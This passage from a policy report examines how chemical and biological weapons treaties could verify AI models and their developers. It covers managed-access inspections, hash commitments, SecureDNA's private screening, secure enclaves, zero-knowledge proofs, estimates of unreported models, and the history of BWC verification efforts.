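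*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, describes the treaty's stricter rules for challenge inspections. One member can demand such an inspection at any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The table combines the steps of both kinds of inspection and gives a possible equivalent of each step for an AI model and its logs.

| Step | At a chemical plant | For a model and its logs |
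|---|---|---|
| Set the question | A written mandate names the site and the aims | The mandate names the model, the period and the suspected misuse |
| Brief the inspectors | The company explains the site and points out what is sensitive | The developer lists the model's versions, the computers that run them and the logs it keeps |
| Cover what is unrelated | The company covers equipment and removes papers | The developer hides the model's parameters, customers' names and unrelated projects |
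| Show it another way | The company lifts part of a cover, or lets an inspector look in from the doorway | The developer runs an agreed search of the logs while inspectors watch, and shows them the number of matches |
| Limit the analysis | A sample test may report only whether listed chemicals are present | A program may report only whether the logs contain queries on listed subjects |
| Choose at random | Inspectors pick buildings or files | Inspectors pick days or individual log entries |
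| Compare totals | Inspectors compare chemicals received with chemicals used, sold and lost | Inspectors compare computing time with declared training and logged queries |
| Leave | Inspectors take the agreed report and erase their drives | The logs stay with the developer, and the authority keeps the report |

In a challenge inspection, a government that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern by other means. It may limit access to protect national security, but not to conceal a violation. UKNA advises companies to use managed access sparingly, because routine use makes inspectors suspicious and leads to more questions.

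Refusing access also has consequences. If records are missing or inspectors can't see enough, the inspectors may report an "uncertainty", which suggests to every other member that the country is breaking the treaty. A British company responsible for this could be prosecuted. An AI inspection would need a similar penalty, because otherwise a developer could cover everything and wait for the inspectors to leave.

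The United Kingdom receives about ten routine inspections a year, and UKNA reports that most end without incident. The *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin*, from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, confirms that no country has ever undergone a challenge inspection, although several have held practice exercises. Managed access therefore has a good record at declared factories whose owners expect to pass, but it is untested at secret sites whose owners have something to hide.

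The BWC has no inspectors who could adopt these procedures. Stiefel and colleagues recommend starting with trial site visits that include sampling and data collection while protecting intellectual property. A volunteer laboratory could include one of its AI models in such a visit, which would take little extra effort and test whether the measures in the right-hand column of the table work.

Inspecting AI developers the way chemical plants are inspected would probably fail at one point, because developers can change the evidence before inspectors arrive. A company can't easily replace a chemical reactor in the 48 hours before an inspection, but a developer can swap models or edit logs in minutes. Inspectors need a way to check that the files they see are the ones that existed before the visit.

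### Four technical methods

Cryptographers and chip makers have developed several tools that help with this and related problems.

| Method | What the authority learns | What stays hidden | What it must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint, or hash | A record has not changed since a certain date | The record, until its owner shows it | That the record was true in the first place |
| Private matching | Whether two lists share any entries | The other entries | Both lists, and whoever holds the secret key |
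| Secure enclave | A secret model's score on a secret test | The model from the tester, and the test from the developer | The chip, its maker and the program inside |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A particular model achieved a particular score | The model's parameters | The proof software, and that this is the model people use |

### Fingerprints that fix a record

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters that serves as the file's fingerprint. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string. With a good function, nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint, or to work out a file from its fingerprint except by guessing.

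A developer could send the authority a fingerprint of its query log every midnight. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the queries. If the authority asked six months later to see the log for 3 May, the developer would show it, and inspectors would recompute the fingerprint and compare it with the one sent that night. Any edit made since then would change the fingerprint. If a laboratory fingerprints a model's parameter file before a safety test, inspectors can later use the same method to check whether the model in use is the one that passed.

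Hashing takes very little computation, even for a large model, but it can't distinguish harmless changes from dangerous ones. Rounding a model's parameters slightly, which developers often do to save memory, changes the fingerprint as completely as training it on dangerous viruses would. A mismatch is therefore a reason to ask questions, not proof of wrongdoing.

#### How a published list can leak

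Fingerprints don't keep data secret if someone can guess the data. Suppose a company has a secret list of toxic molecules, like the 40,000 from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, and publishes a plain hash of each molecule so that it can later prove what was on the list.

An attacker doesn't need to reverse the hashes. If there are a billion plausible candidates, the attacker can hash every one and look for matches. Hardware that computes ten billion hashes a second would need

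1,000,000,000 candidates ÷ 10,000,000,000 hashes per second = 0.1 seconds.

After a tenth of a second, the attacker knows which candidate molecules are on the list. The hash function worked as intended, but the company was wrong to use it on something with only a billion likely values.

The remedy is to add a long random value to each molecule before hashing:

fingerprint = hash(secret random value + molecule)

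If the random value is 128 bits long, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. The attacker now has to try all of them with each candidate molecule, which would take the same hardware about 10²¹ years.

Each molecule needs its own random value, and the company has to keep the values secret. If it used one value for the whole list, it would have to reveal that value to prove a single entry, and the recipient could then guess the other entries in a tenth of a second. With separate values, inspectors can pick 50 entries at random and check them without learning the rest. The company must also store the values safely, because it can't prove the entries without them.

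The problem extends beyond molecules to email addresses, telephone numbers and answers such as "passed" or "failed", which are all easy to guess. An AI company that shared plain hashes of its suspicious customers' phone numbers would in effect be sharing the numbers.

### Private matching and SecureDNA

Random values protect a list but prevent it from being compared with another. If two companies each add their own random value to the same customer's address, the fingerprints won't match. Using a shared secret value makes them match, but either company can use the secret to guess the other's list.

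SecureDNA, a free screening system for makers of synthetic DNA, avoids this problem by giving the secret to a third party. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes how SecureDNA compares customers' orders with a list of hazardous sequences. The orders may be trade secrets, and the list may be an information hazard.

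1. The DNA maker's software cuts an order into short overlapping pieces and disguises each one with a random value.
2. Separate computers, the keyservers, apply a secret key to the disguised pieces. They can't see what the pieces are.
3. The DNA maker's software removes the disguise, which leaves a fingerprint made with a key it never sees.
4. It sends the fingerprints to a database of hazards, which the system has fingerprinted with the same key.
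5. The database looks for matches and returns "accepted", "alert" or "denied".

If an order matches no hazard in the database, the database operator learns the order's length and perhaps that parts of it resemble another customer's order. If there is a match, the operator also learns which hazard's fingerprints were involved. The DNA maker learns whether the order is dangerous, as intended.

Anyone who obtained the key could start guessing again, so no single keyserver has all of it. In one arrangement, the key is divided among five servers, any three of which can do the work together. The shares also change regularly, for example every two weeks, so a thief would have to break into three servers within the same period. The keyservers limit how many pieces a customer can check, so no one can submit millions of guesses to discover the hazard list.

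The most useful part for an authority is the receipt, a signed and dated statement from the database of how many pieces it checked and against which version of the list. A DNA maker can store the receipt and later show an inspector that it screened an order, without revealing the order. Baum and colleagues also suggest keeping fingerprints of past orders and releasing the old keys after a catastrophe, so that investigators could search those orders for a threat that was unknown when the orders were placed.

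#### Results and costs

Baum and colleagues ran the system on more than 67 million letters of DNA that companies in the United States, Europe and China had made for customers. The system would have refused 0.41% of the genes. They found that every refused gene was closely related to the hazard it matched, and they estimated that fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide would be refused at first. A laboratory with a biosafety officer's approval can attach a digital permit to its order and receive the DNA anyway.

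One prototype for screening DNA privately could check ten billion letters a year on rented computers costing about $8,000. Its developers estimated that $50,000 of hardware could screen all the DNA made in the world for the following five years. Private checks are therefore cheap at this scale, at least when they compare short strings.

These figures come from the people who built the system. Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025) examined it as outsiders in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*. They found a flaw in how the computers identify one another, though they did not break the cryptography. The keyservers and the database did not reliably verify who was connecting to them. An attacker who lured an honest DNA maker into connecting to a corrupted server could pose as that company and get around the limit on queries.

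The SecureDNA team corrected this in a later version of the software. It also told Sherman and colleagues that it relies partly on monitoring for unusual behaviour, using code that it has not published. Outsiders can check the mathematics but not the monitoring.

They also have to trust the SecureDNA Foundation, which creates the key, issues the digital certificates and distributes updates. Baum and colleagues wrote that, by design, nobody would know the full list of hazards, but in the system Sherman and colleagues analysed, a curator who fills the database knows it. This matters little while most entries are published pathogens, but it would matter a great deal if scientists started adding secret ones.

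A receipt proves that screening took place but doesn't show how well it worked. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests screening quality separately. Since August 2025, according to NIST, DNA suppliers have been able to take a monthly test of 1,000 sequences, of which 200 are known to be dangerous, 200 are known to be harmless, and 600 are ungraded. SecureDNA and two other organisations pass the results to NIST without the suppliers' names. This lets the government learn how well the industry screens without seeing customers' orders.

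The November 2026 US policy on DNA screening gives NIST much of the job of implementing the rules, so the agency's work is about to grow. Wang reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts the money will arrive in time.

#### Matching AI customers

The same technique could help AI companies and DNA suppliers compare lists of suspicious customers. An independent body would hold the key, and each company would learn only which of its own customers the others had also flagged.

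Matching customer details across companies would be less reliable than matching DNA. A DNA sequence is the same whoever orders it, but one person can have several email addresses and spell an institute's name three ways. Companies would have to agree on a standard form for each detail before comparing their lists. A dishonest participant could also fill its list with guesses, such as every scientist at a rival firm, to find out whom the others suspect. Limiting queries, as SecureDNA does, would partly address this, but having an auditor who can inspect the lists would work better.

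### Secure enclaves for testing models

When an evaluator tests a model, the developer doesn't want to give away the model, and the evaluator doesn't want to show the developer the questions. At present, one side usually shares what it wanted to keep secret.

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer chip. It encrypts the data in its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read them. It can also produce a signed statement of exactly which program it is running, including the program's fingerprint. An evaluation would go like this:

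1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a testing program and read its code.
2. The enclave loads the program, and both sides check the signed statement.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted model, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions.
4. The program runs the test, releases the agreed result and deletes everything else.

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has tried this with the UK AI Security Institute. Their published pilot used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and a set of biology questions as public stand-ins for the two secrets. It showed that the procedure works from beginning to end, but not that a leading developer would put its best model into someone else's enclave.

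Speed is not the main obstacle. In 2024, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found that the protected mode of Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7%.

The greater worry is that the protection may fail. In 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secrets from enclaves on modern Intel and AMD chips using equipment that cost under $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the computer, so in a test of a dangerous biological model, a developer hosting the machine could extract the evaluator's questions, and an evaluator hosting it could extract the model. To reduce this risk, a third party could host the machine, or inspectors could seal it, much as they seal their room at a chemical plant.

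The result can also leak information. An evaluator who submits one question at a time and gets a score after each will learn which ones the model can answer, which may be the detail both sides wanted to protect. The agreed program should accept only large batches and limit the number of runs. For a biological model, it could release a single fact, such as whether the score crossed a threshold, along with the margin.

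### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing why it is true. Here, the statement would be that a model with a certain fingerprint achieved a certain score on a certain test. This method needs no special chip, so it avoids the problem of who owns the machine.

The developer first publishes a fingerprint of the model, made with a secret random value. The evaluator then sends the questions, and the developer runs the model on them. Software translates every step of the calculation into a huge set of equations, which all hold only if the developer ran the fingerprinted model correctly. The mathematics spreads any error across almost the whole proof, so the evaluator can catch a false answer with near certainty by checking a few random points, without ever seeing the model's parameters.

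The developer must commit to a model before seeing the evaluator's questions. Otherwise, the developer could train the model to look harmless, and the proof would still be valid but would apply to a model prepared for the test. Unlike an enclave, this method shows the developer the questions, so the evaluator needs new ones each time.

Most of the computation goes into producing the proof. In 2024, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang of the University of Waterloo presented zkLLM, which could prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. In 2025, another system, zkGPT, proved a run of the much smaller GPT-2 in under 25 seconds.

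If each question takes 15 minutes, a test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions would take 250 hours, or more than ten days, on one machine. Evo 2, the large DNA model, has 40 billion parameters, so a run might take about 45 minutes if run time rose in proportion to model size. This estimate is rough because Evo 2 also differs in design from the models in these experiments. The leading chatbots are probably far larger than Evo 2.

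Zero-knowledge proofs are much better suited to small models. The hypothetical generator of drug-like molecules discussed earlier has 10 million parameters, making it about 1,300 times smaller than the model in the zkLLM experiment. Its small size keeps it below compute thresholds but also makes the computation needed for a proof manageable. These proofs may therefore be practical for specialised chemical and biological models well before they are practical for chatbots.

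Someone still has to check which model the proof covers. Proof systems generally work with whole numbers, so developers use a slightly rounded version of the model, which may behave a little differently. The evaluator also needs evidence that the fingerprinted model is the one customers or military scientists use. An inspector could provide this by computing the running system's fingerprint during a visit.

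### A shared ledger for treaty reports

Governments could apply the simplest of these methods, the fingerprint, to the reports they send one another. Smith and colleagues propose that BWC members store time-stamped hashes of their yearly CBMs, new laws and supporting documents on a shared ledger. Because several participants would maintain the ledger together, none could alter an old entry without the others noticing. Each government would keep control of the documents themselves.

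A government may struggle to show what it knew or reported five years ago if its staff and computer systems have changed. With a ledger, it could produce the old file and prove that nobody had altered it. Smith and colleagues see this mainly as an administrative aid. They point out that a ledger can't settle disagreements about what a document means or whether it is complete.

Fingerprinting would add little to the CBMs. Every member can already download the others' reports and keep copies, so anyone who had saved an old report could catch a government that quietly rewrote it. Fingerprinting would be more useful for documents that governments don't share, such as a defence institute's inventory of models or the test results behind a one-line answer. A government could fingerprint these now and disclose them only if another member raised a concern.

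Smith and colleagues also warn that data about a record, such as its date and author, can be sensitive even when its content stays hidden. If a ledger showed that a biodefence institute normally updated its files once a month but did so every night in March, a rival would learn that something had happened. Plain hashes would also reveal when a government had resubmitted a form unchanged, because the hash would match last year's. Adding a fresh random value to each record before hashing would prevent such matches but would not hide the timing of updates. To hide the timing, governments could send entries on a fixed schedule whether or not anything had changed.

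No government uses such a tool for BWC reporting yet, according to Smith and colleagues. The closest example they mention for the weapons treaties is MATCH 2.0, a prototype ledger for resolving discrepancies in chemical trade under the CWC. They also describe TradeLens, a ledger for world trade that the shipping company Maersk and IBM built and then closed because too few companies joined. Many BWC members don't even submit CBMs, so a treaty ledger could easily fail for the same reason. The members could start more cheaply by having the treaty's support unit publish a fingerprint of each report it receives.

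### Records that nobody supplied

All these methods prove statements only about the data someone chose to supply, so the fingerprints can match and the proofs can be valid even when something has been left out. A ministry with two models can fingerprint one, test it honestly in an enclave and never mention the other. An AI company can remove five customers from its list before the matching starts, and a developer can leave a night's queries out of the log before hashing it.

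Managed access has the same limit, though inspectors at a plant can at least notice an extra door or a pipe leading to a building that isn't on the map. A cryptographic proof contains no such clues. To find a model that its owner left out of a report, an authority has to compare the report with evidence the owner does not control.

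## Testing whether the reports are complete and true

Most omissions from reports will be honest mistakes. An official forgets a model, or a laboratory does not know it has to report, and a letter is enough to correct the record. The hard case is a government that runs a weapons programme behind a civilian company, because the government has decided in advance what the company will report and how it will answer questions.

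### A weapons programme behind a drug company

Blum, who warned of shell companies and start-ups bought as fronts, also explains in the chemical weapons chapter of Reinhold and colleagues why a secret weapons programme would want civilian cover. A secret laboratory can't recruit openly or attract investors, so it would struggle to compete with pharmaceutical and AI companies for chemists and money. It is easier for the programme to let a civilian business do the research and then take the results.

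The Soviet Union did something similar from the 1970s through Biopreparat, officially a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people, many of whom worked on biological weapons. The cover was convincing partly because it did make medicines.

AI could make this kind of cover more effective. A company that trains a model to recognise toxic molecules needs the same data, chips and staff whether it wants to discard those molecules or keep them. Either way, the training run would use the same amount of electricity, and the finished model might be identical. Smith and colleagues make a similar point about biological research in general, which often takes the same form whether its purpose is peaceful or prohibited. An inspector who watches a training run therefore can't tell its purpose, but may notice that the model doesn't fit the company's other business.

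### What outsiders can see

The three factors that Stiefel and colleagues use to describe a weapons programme are not equally visible from outside.

| Factor | In a programme that uses AI | What outside evidence can show |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Computers, data, laboratories, staff and money | Buildings and large purchases, but rarely a small model on ordinary hardware |
| Capability | The knowledge to use the model and turn its designs into substances | Some of the expertise, through papers, patents and recruitment |
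| Intent | The reason for the work | Only contradictions between the stated purpose and the activity |

Capacity alone is a poor guide to intent. Fort Detrick, the US Army site in Maryland that once housed the American biological weapons programme, has far more capacity now than it did then, yet Stiefel and colleagues describe its current work as peaceful. Al-Qaeda had the resources for a biological programme but lacked the knowledge, so it had to look for people who had it.

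### Public records

The least intrusive checks use publicly available information. Scientists want to publish, and companies must describe an invention to patent it, so papers and patents show who is working on what. Analysts can compare these with a government's reports. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* suggests flagging a facility that was active in a field and abruptly publishes much less, which may mean that it has moved to secret work or that it has lost its grant.

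Company registers and investment records are more useful for detecting front companies. A drug-discovery firm is worth questioning if it has an obscure new owner, steady funding and no drug in trials after several years, though many honest start-ups also fit this description. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995, bought chemicals through front companies, and the authorities did not connect the evidence in time to prevent the attack.

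Trade records helped expose Iraq's biological weapons programme. In 1995 UN inspectors confronted Iraqi officials with documents showing that the country had imported more growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow microbes, than civilian uses could explain. The documents did not prove that Iraq had made weapons, but Stiefel and colleagues report that this evidence pressured the officials into an admission.

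Customs records would reveal less about an AI model than about growth media. Growth media have their own international customs code, although the published figures are national totals that do not identify the buyer. Someone can download a model from another country without filing a customs form. Chips do go through customs, but a small chemical model needs so few that they would not stand out among ordinary imports.

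Some of the best open-source investigations also use material that is not really open. In 2020, the investigative group Bellingcat and its partners relied heavily on leaked telephone records to link scientists at Russian institutes to military intelligence officers suspected of poisonings. A treaty organisation could hardly buy such records.

### Estimating how many models are missing

Public records can also help an authority estimate how many models developers have failed to report. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

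The following numbers are illustrative. A national register lists 200 models. Researchers who have not seen the register search scientific papers and find 150 models, of which 120 are also on the register. Developers therefore registered 80% of the models that the search found. If they registered the same share of all models, then the 200 on the register are 80% of the total:

estimated total = 200 × 150 ÷ 120 = 250

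The two lists together contain 230 different models (200 + 150 − 120), so about 20 of the estimated 250 are on neither. Developers have failed to report about 50 models in total. The search found 30 of these, so the authority can write to their developers.

The calculation assumes that developers are as likely to register a model that researchers can't find as one they can. This is doubtful, because a university group that publishes its work is probably more willing to register it too. The register contains 80 models the search missed. If those are 80% of all the models the search missed, another 20 are missing from both, as before. That number rises quickly as the percentage falls.

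| Share of models missed by the search that developers registered | Models on neither list | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 250 |
| 50% | 80 | 310 |
| 20% | 320 | 550 |

The authority can't tell from the two lists alone which row is right. Differences in how the lists name the same model can also distort the estimate. If analysts miss 10 matches for this reason, they will count only 110, and the estimate will rise to about 273.

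The method cannot detect a programme that hides from both lists. Suppose a defence ministry has secret models, registers none and publishes nothing about them. The 200, the 150 and the 120 stay the same, so the estimate is still 250 whether the ministry has 15 secret models or a thousand. An authority can use the calculation to find out how well ordinary developers follow a reporting rule, but not to rule out concealment. A third list, such as customers of cloud computing companies, would help only if the secret models had some chance of appearing on it.

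### Comparing successive reports

Governments can compare a country's report with the previous year's. This works well for catching mistakes, but the history of the BWC shows that it does little to expose a careful lie. According to Stiefel and colleagues, only nine members have submitted confidence-building measures every year since the exchange began in 1987. One of them is Russia, which took over the Soviet Union's membership, so the Soviet Union was sending its reports every year while Biopreparat was working on weapons. Russia acknowledged the offensive programme in its report only in 1992, after a defector had exposed it and the Soviet state had collapsed.

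Chemical declarations are easier to check, because the OPCW can compare them with samples and plant records. Syria joined the CWC in 2013 and then amended its first declaration many times as OPCW staff asked about gaps and inconsistencies. Libya joined in 2004, but the OPCW learned of a hidden stock of chemical munitions there only in 2011, when a new government declared it.

If states reported their AI models, comparing a defence institute's lists over time might show that a model had disappeared. The institute might have deleted it, renamed it or moved it to a secret unit, so the government would have to explain why it was no longer listed.

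Outside analysts have far fewer reports to compare than governments do. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review, 113 BWC members submitted reports in 2025, but 74 of them made their reports available only to other members. Analysts using software trained only on the public reports would have 39 countries to study, and would probably raise most of their questions about the governments that had been most open.

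### Interviews and whistleblowers

People inside a programme can describe its purpose, which outsiders can't learn from trade figures and satellite images. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and gave Western governments their first detailed account of the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1992 the chemist Vil Mirzayanov revealed that Russia had developed a new family of nerve agents, now known as Novichok. Russian authorities arrested him, and CWC members did not add these agents to the treaty's schedules until 2019, after someone used one in an attempted assassination in England.

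Whistleblowers can also be wrong or dishonest. Before invading Iraq in 2003, the United States publicly cited a defector's account of mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. Investigators found no such laboratories after the invasion, and the defector later admitted inventing the story.

Interviews with people who have no secrets to reveal can be valuable too. In 1979 dozens of people died of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and the government blamed contaminated meat. American scientists went there in 1992 and asked the victims' families where each person had lived and worked. Most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of a military laboratory on the same day.

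The engineers who built a model know which results they rewarded during training and which outputs they kept. Inspectors could question several of them separately and compare their answers with laboratory notebooks. But Blum warns that the staff of a front company may not know whom they really work for, and so could mislead inspectors even if they answer every question honestly.

The whistleblower clauses in American AI laws offer little protection to someone who works for a foreign government's secret programme. Stiefel and colleagues therefore want international protection for whistleblowers, with an encrypted channel for anonymous reports. Even if the channel can hide a whistleblower's name, the contents of a report from a small team may be enough to identify who wrote it.

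### Peer review between states

In a peer review, a government invites experts from other countries to visit its laboratories and examine its safety rules. France held the first under the BWC in 2013, and by August 2025, 43 members had taken part in six exercises. There seems to be no public record of an exercise that exposed a violation. The host controls the subject, the participants and access to the results. Stiefel and colleagues note that critics have called the exercises "largely illusory".

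This criticism is fair if peer reviews are meant to catch cheating. They are better at finding weak rules and introducing scientists who can later call each other when something looks odd. Longer contact has achieved more. Around the end of the Cold War, American scientists began working with former Soviet weapons laboratories and saw staff dismantle equipment and move to peaceful research.

A host could easily include an AI model in a peer review by letting visitors watch it perform harmless tasks and compare the results with the host's description of it. If every host used the same method, reviewers could also compare results across countries. However, a host with a second, secret model would demonstrate only the first, so the visitors might not learn that the second exists.

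### Site visits with data collection

Inspectors can learn more if they choose the site themselves and collect samples and records, but they may still need other evidence. When UN inspectors first visited Al Hakam, Iraq's main factory for biological agents, in 1991, Iraqi officials told them it was an animal feed factory. Iraq admitted the factory's real purpose in 1995, after the confrontation over growth media, and the inspectors had it destroyed in 1996.

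British and American experts had a similar experience when they visited Biopreparat sites in 1991. They saw equipment that was hard to reconcile with vaccine research, including chambers for testing aerosols, but their hosts denied that it had a military purpose. In 1992 Britain, the United States and Russia agreed to a wider series of visits, but the arrangement broke down within a few years without giving visitors access to Russia's military laboratories.

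Biological sampling has improved greatly. Inspectors can take samples from drains, ventilation grates, freezers and used gloves. An older test detects the DNA of a particular organism, so inspectors have to know what to look for. With metagenomic sequencing, they can read all the genetic material in a sample and find organisms that nobody declared. Either method might reveal that a laboratory had made something a model designed, though neither can detect an algorithm.

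Stiefel and colleagues recommend checking the algorithm itself by examining the digital traces of research, including versions of datasets, log files and records of requests to outside AI services. Under managed access, a company could shield records irrelevant to the inspectors' question. Inspectors might discover, for example, that a model declared for designing painkillers had been used mostly on molecules that the company never made, tested or patented. They would have good reason to ask why, but the company might truthfully reply that most candidates in drug discovery fail.

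Physical evidence could help test that answer. If purchasing records show that the company bought ingredients for some of the supposedly abandoned molecules, its explanation becomes much less plausible. A visit is therefore most useful when inspectors arrive with trade data, earlier reports or a whistleblower's account. They will find little if the sensitive work was done on a laptop that was removed before they arrived.

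### VEREX and the failed protocol

Diplomats have already argued about most of these checks. VEREX, the BWC's expert group of the early 1990s, included interviews and sampling among 21 possible measures. In 1993 it concluded that no single measure would be enough but that some could be useful in combination. The next year, the BWC's members created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol.

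By 2001 the group's chair had produced a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required members to declare biodefence programmes, laboratories with the highest level of containment and certain other facilities. A new organisation would have visited randomly chosen declared sites and investigated suspected violations, including at undeclared sites.

The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued mainly that the measures would not catch a determined cheat, because a country could hide a weapons programme in an ordinary laboratory that it did not have to declare. It and its drug companies also feared that visits would expose American biodefence work and trade secrets. Because the group worked by consensus, the negotiations collapsed.

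Supporters of the protocol, including the European Union, argued that declarations and visits would make cheating harder, clear up misunderstandings and give members an agreed way to investigate suspicions. They did not expect the protocol to uncover every programme. Some thought that negotiators had already weakened the text too much in order to satisfy industry.

The history of Iraq supports both sides. Inspectors who visited Al Hakam could not prove what it was for, which is what the United States feared would happen under the protocol. But they could keep returning and asking questions, and eventually Iraq could no longer maintain its story. UN inspectors had far stronger powers in a defeated Iraq than the protocol would have given anyone, so routine visits under the protocol would probably have achieved less.

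Technology has also weakened one part of the American argument. In *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance*, Revill (2024) points to open-source methods and microbial forensics (tracing microbes to their source), which were not available during the negotiations. Revill, who heads the weapons of mass destruction programme at the UN's disarmament research institute, also found that a gap remained between what was technically possible and the members' views.

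### The US proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump promised the UN General Assembly an American-led campaign to enforce the BWC, built around "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement surprised specialists because the United States had opposed a verification system for more than two decades. *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a critical post on the disarmament blog The Trench, reports that the announcement took up less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech and that the White House published no plan to go with it.

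American officials gave more details at a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December 2025. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, listed ways AI could help members complete their reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, investigate incidents and screen DNA orders. He raised verification at the end, without connecting it to AI. Officials avoided a question about how anyone would confirm that an AI verification system worked. The United States submitted no working paper to the negotiators.

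There seems to be no public record of an American design, test or pilot between then and early December 2026. In March 2026 Smith and colleagues found that AI verification was still at the stage of exploratory discussion within the BWC.

#### What AI could add

Revill was one of several specialists who responded to the speech by outlining how AI might help and warning about its limits. The gap Revill described in 2024 helps separate the potential uses from the limits. AI can extend what is technically possible, for instance by reading reports, patents and procurement notices in dozens of languages and finding contradictions that a small staff would miss, but it can't make governments accept the results.

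Georgetown Security Studies Review similarly argues that AI can produce leads for people to examine but cannot create a verification system that members have not agreed to. It proposes a voluntary one-year pilot using public data and existing reports. Members would judge the pilot by whether reports became more complete, how many questions it raised and resolved, and whether participants found it fair. *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention* (Annett, Giordano and Melley, 2026) also concludes that AI can support analysts but not replace human judgement in serious decisions about compliance.

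#### The objections

Smith and colleagues have three main objections to going further. First, social media posts, early versions of papers and genetic databases are incomplete and easy to misread without their context. Second, peaceful and prohibited research look so similar that an algorithm that found a suspicious pattern could seldom supply enough evidence that a particular government broke the treaty. Third, the BWC has no body or agreed procedure for judging an AI system's results, so governments could dispute them endlessly.

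Better models may reduce the first two problems, but they cannot read records that a government never created or released. A government could also plant false papers and company announcements for the system to find. The third objection would remain even if the software were excellent. If an American system's findings led to an accusation against China, Chinese officials would want to know who chose its data, who had tested it and who would hear their appeal, and these questions currently have no answers.

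Any way of checking the reports would require an agreement, and *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026), published by the Center for European Policy Analysis, sees little interest in one. Lewis argues that an AI agreement without China would have limited value and that every additional participant makes agreement harder. That is a serious problem for a system that 189 members are supposed to trust. A pilot among a few willing countries would avoid this problem but would leave out the governments that worry the others most.

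### When a check finds a discrepancy

A discrepancy is a reason to ask a question. Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests that the country concerned should receive a notice with reasons and have time to reply in writing before anyone turns to the treaty's formal procedures. With a few additions, the process for an unreported AI model could look like this:

1. Analysts who did not raise the concern check it for duplicate names, translation errors and outdated records.
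2. The authority privately asks the government or company for an explanation, and gives its reasons and a deadline.
3. If the reply leaves doubt, the authority proposes a limited check, such as an interview or an inspection of selected logs.
4. If doubt remains, a BWC member requests consultations under Article V of the treaty.
5. As a last resort, a member complains to the UN Security Council under Article VI.

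A refusal to answer should have consequences, even though it doesn't prove guilt. The authority could record the question as unresolved and tell other members, who might then examine exports to the company more closely.

The last two steps have a poor record. In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories, which both denied. An Article V meeting ended without agreement, and the Security Council then voted against Russia's request for an investigation. Any permanent member of the Council can also veto an investigation of itself or an ally. The UN Secretary-General can separately investigate the alleged use of biological weapons, but as Stiefel and colleagues point out, this power does not cover secret development or production. Suspicions about an AI model would almost always concern development or production rather than use.

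#### Correcting a false accusation

In August 1998 the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan with cruise missiles. Lewis cites the attack as an extreme example of what can go wrong when officials rely on satellite images and soil from near a site. Lewis says the suspicion concerned biological weapons, but American officials said at the time that the soil contained an ingredient of the nerve agent VX. Outside experts soon questioned the evidence. The next year the United States unfroze the owner's bank accounts but did not publicly withdraw the accusation, and American courts later dismissed a claim for compensation.

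Independent scientists had more success with "yellow rain". In 1981 the United States said these yellow spots came from toxin weapons that the Soviet Union had supplied to its allies in Southeast Asia. The scientists examined samples and found that many were bee droppings. They could do this only because outsiders were able to test the physical evidence.

An authority that accuses someone of hiding an AI model should preserve the data it relied on and the version of any software it used. The accused should be able to see as much of this evidence as security allows and have an independent expert repeat the analysis. If the accusation turns out to be wrong, the authority should tell everyone who received it, correct its own files and ask governments to restore any licences they suspended. It should also find the record that caused the error and recheck other cases that relied on it.

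A small drug company could lose its investors and suppliers within weeks of a public accusation, and a correction may come too late. The authority should therefore keep the first three steps confidential unless the public is in immediate danger.
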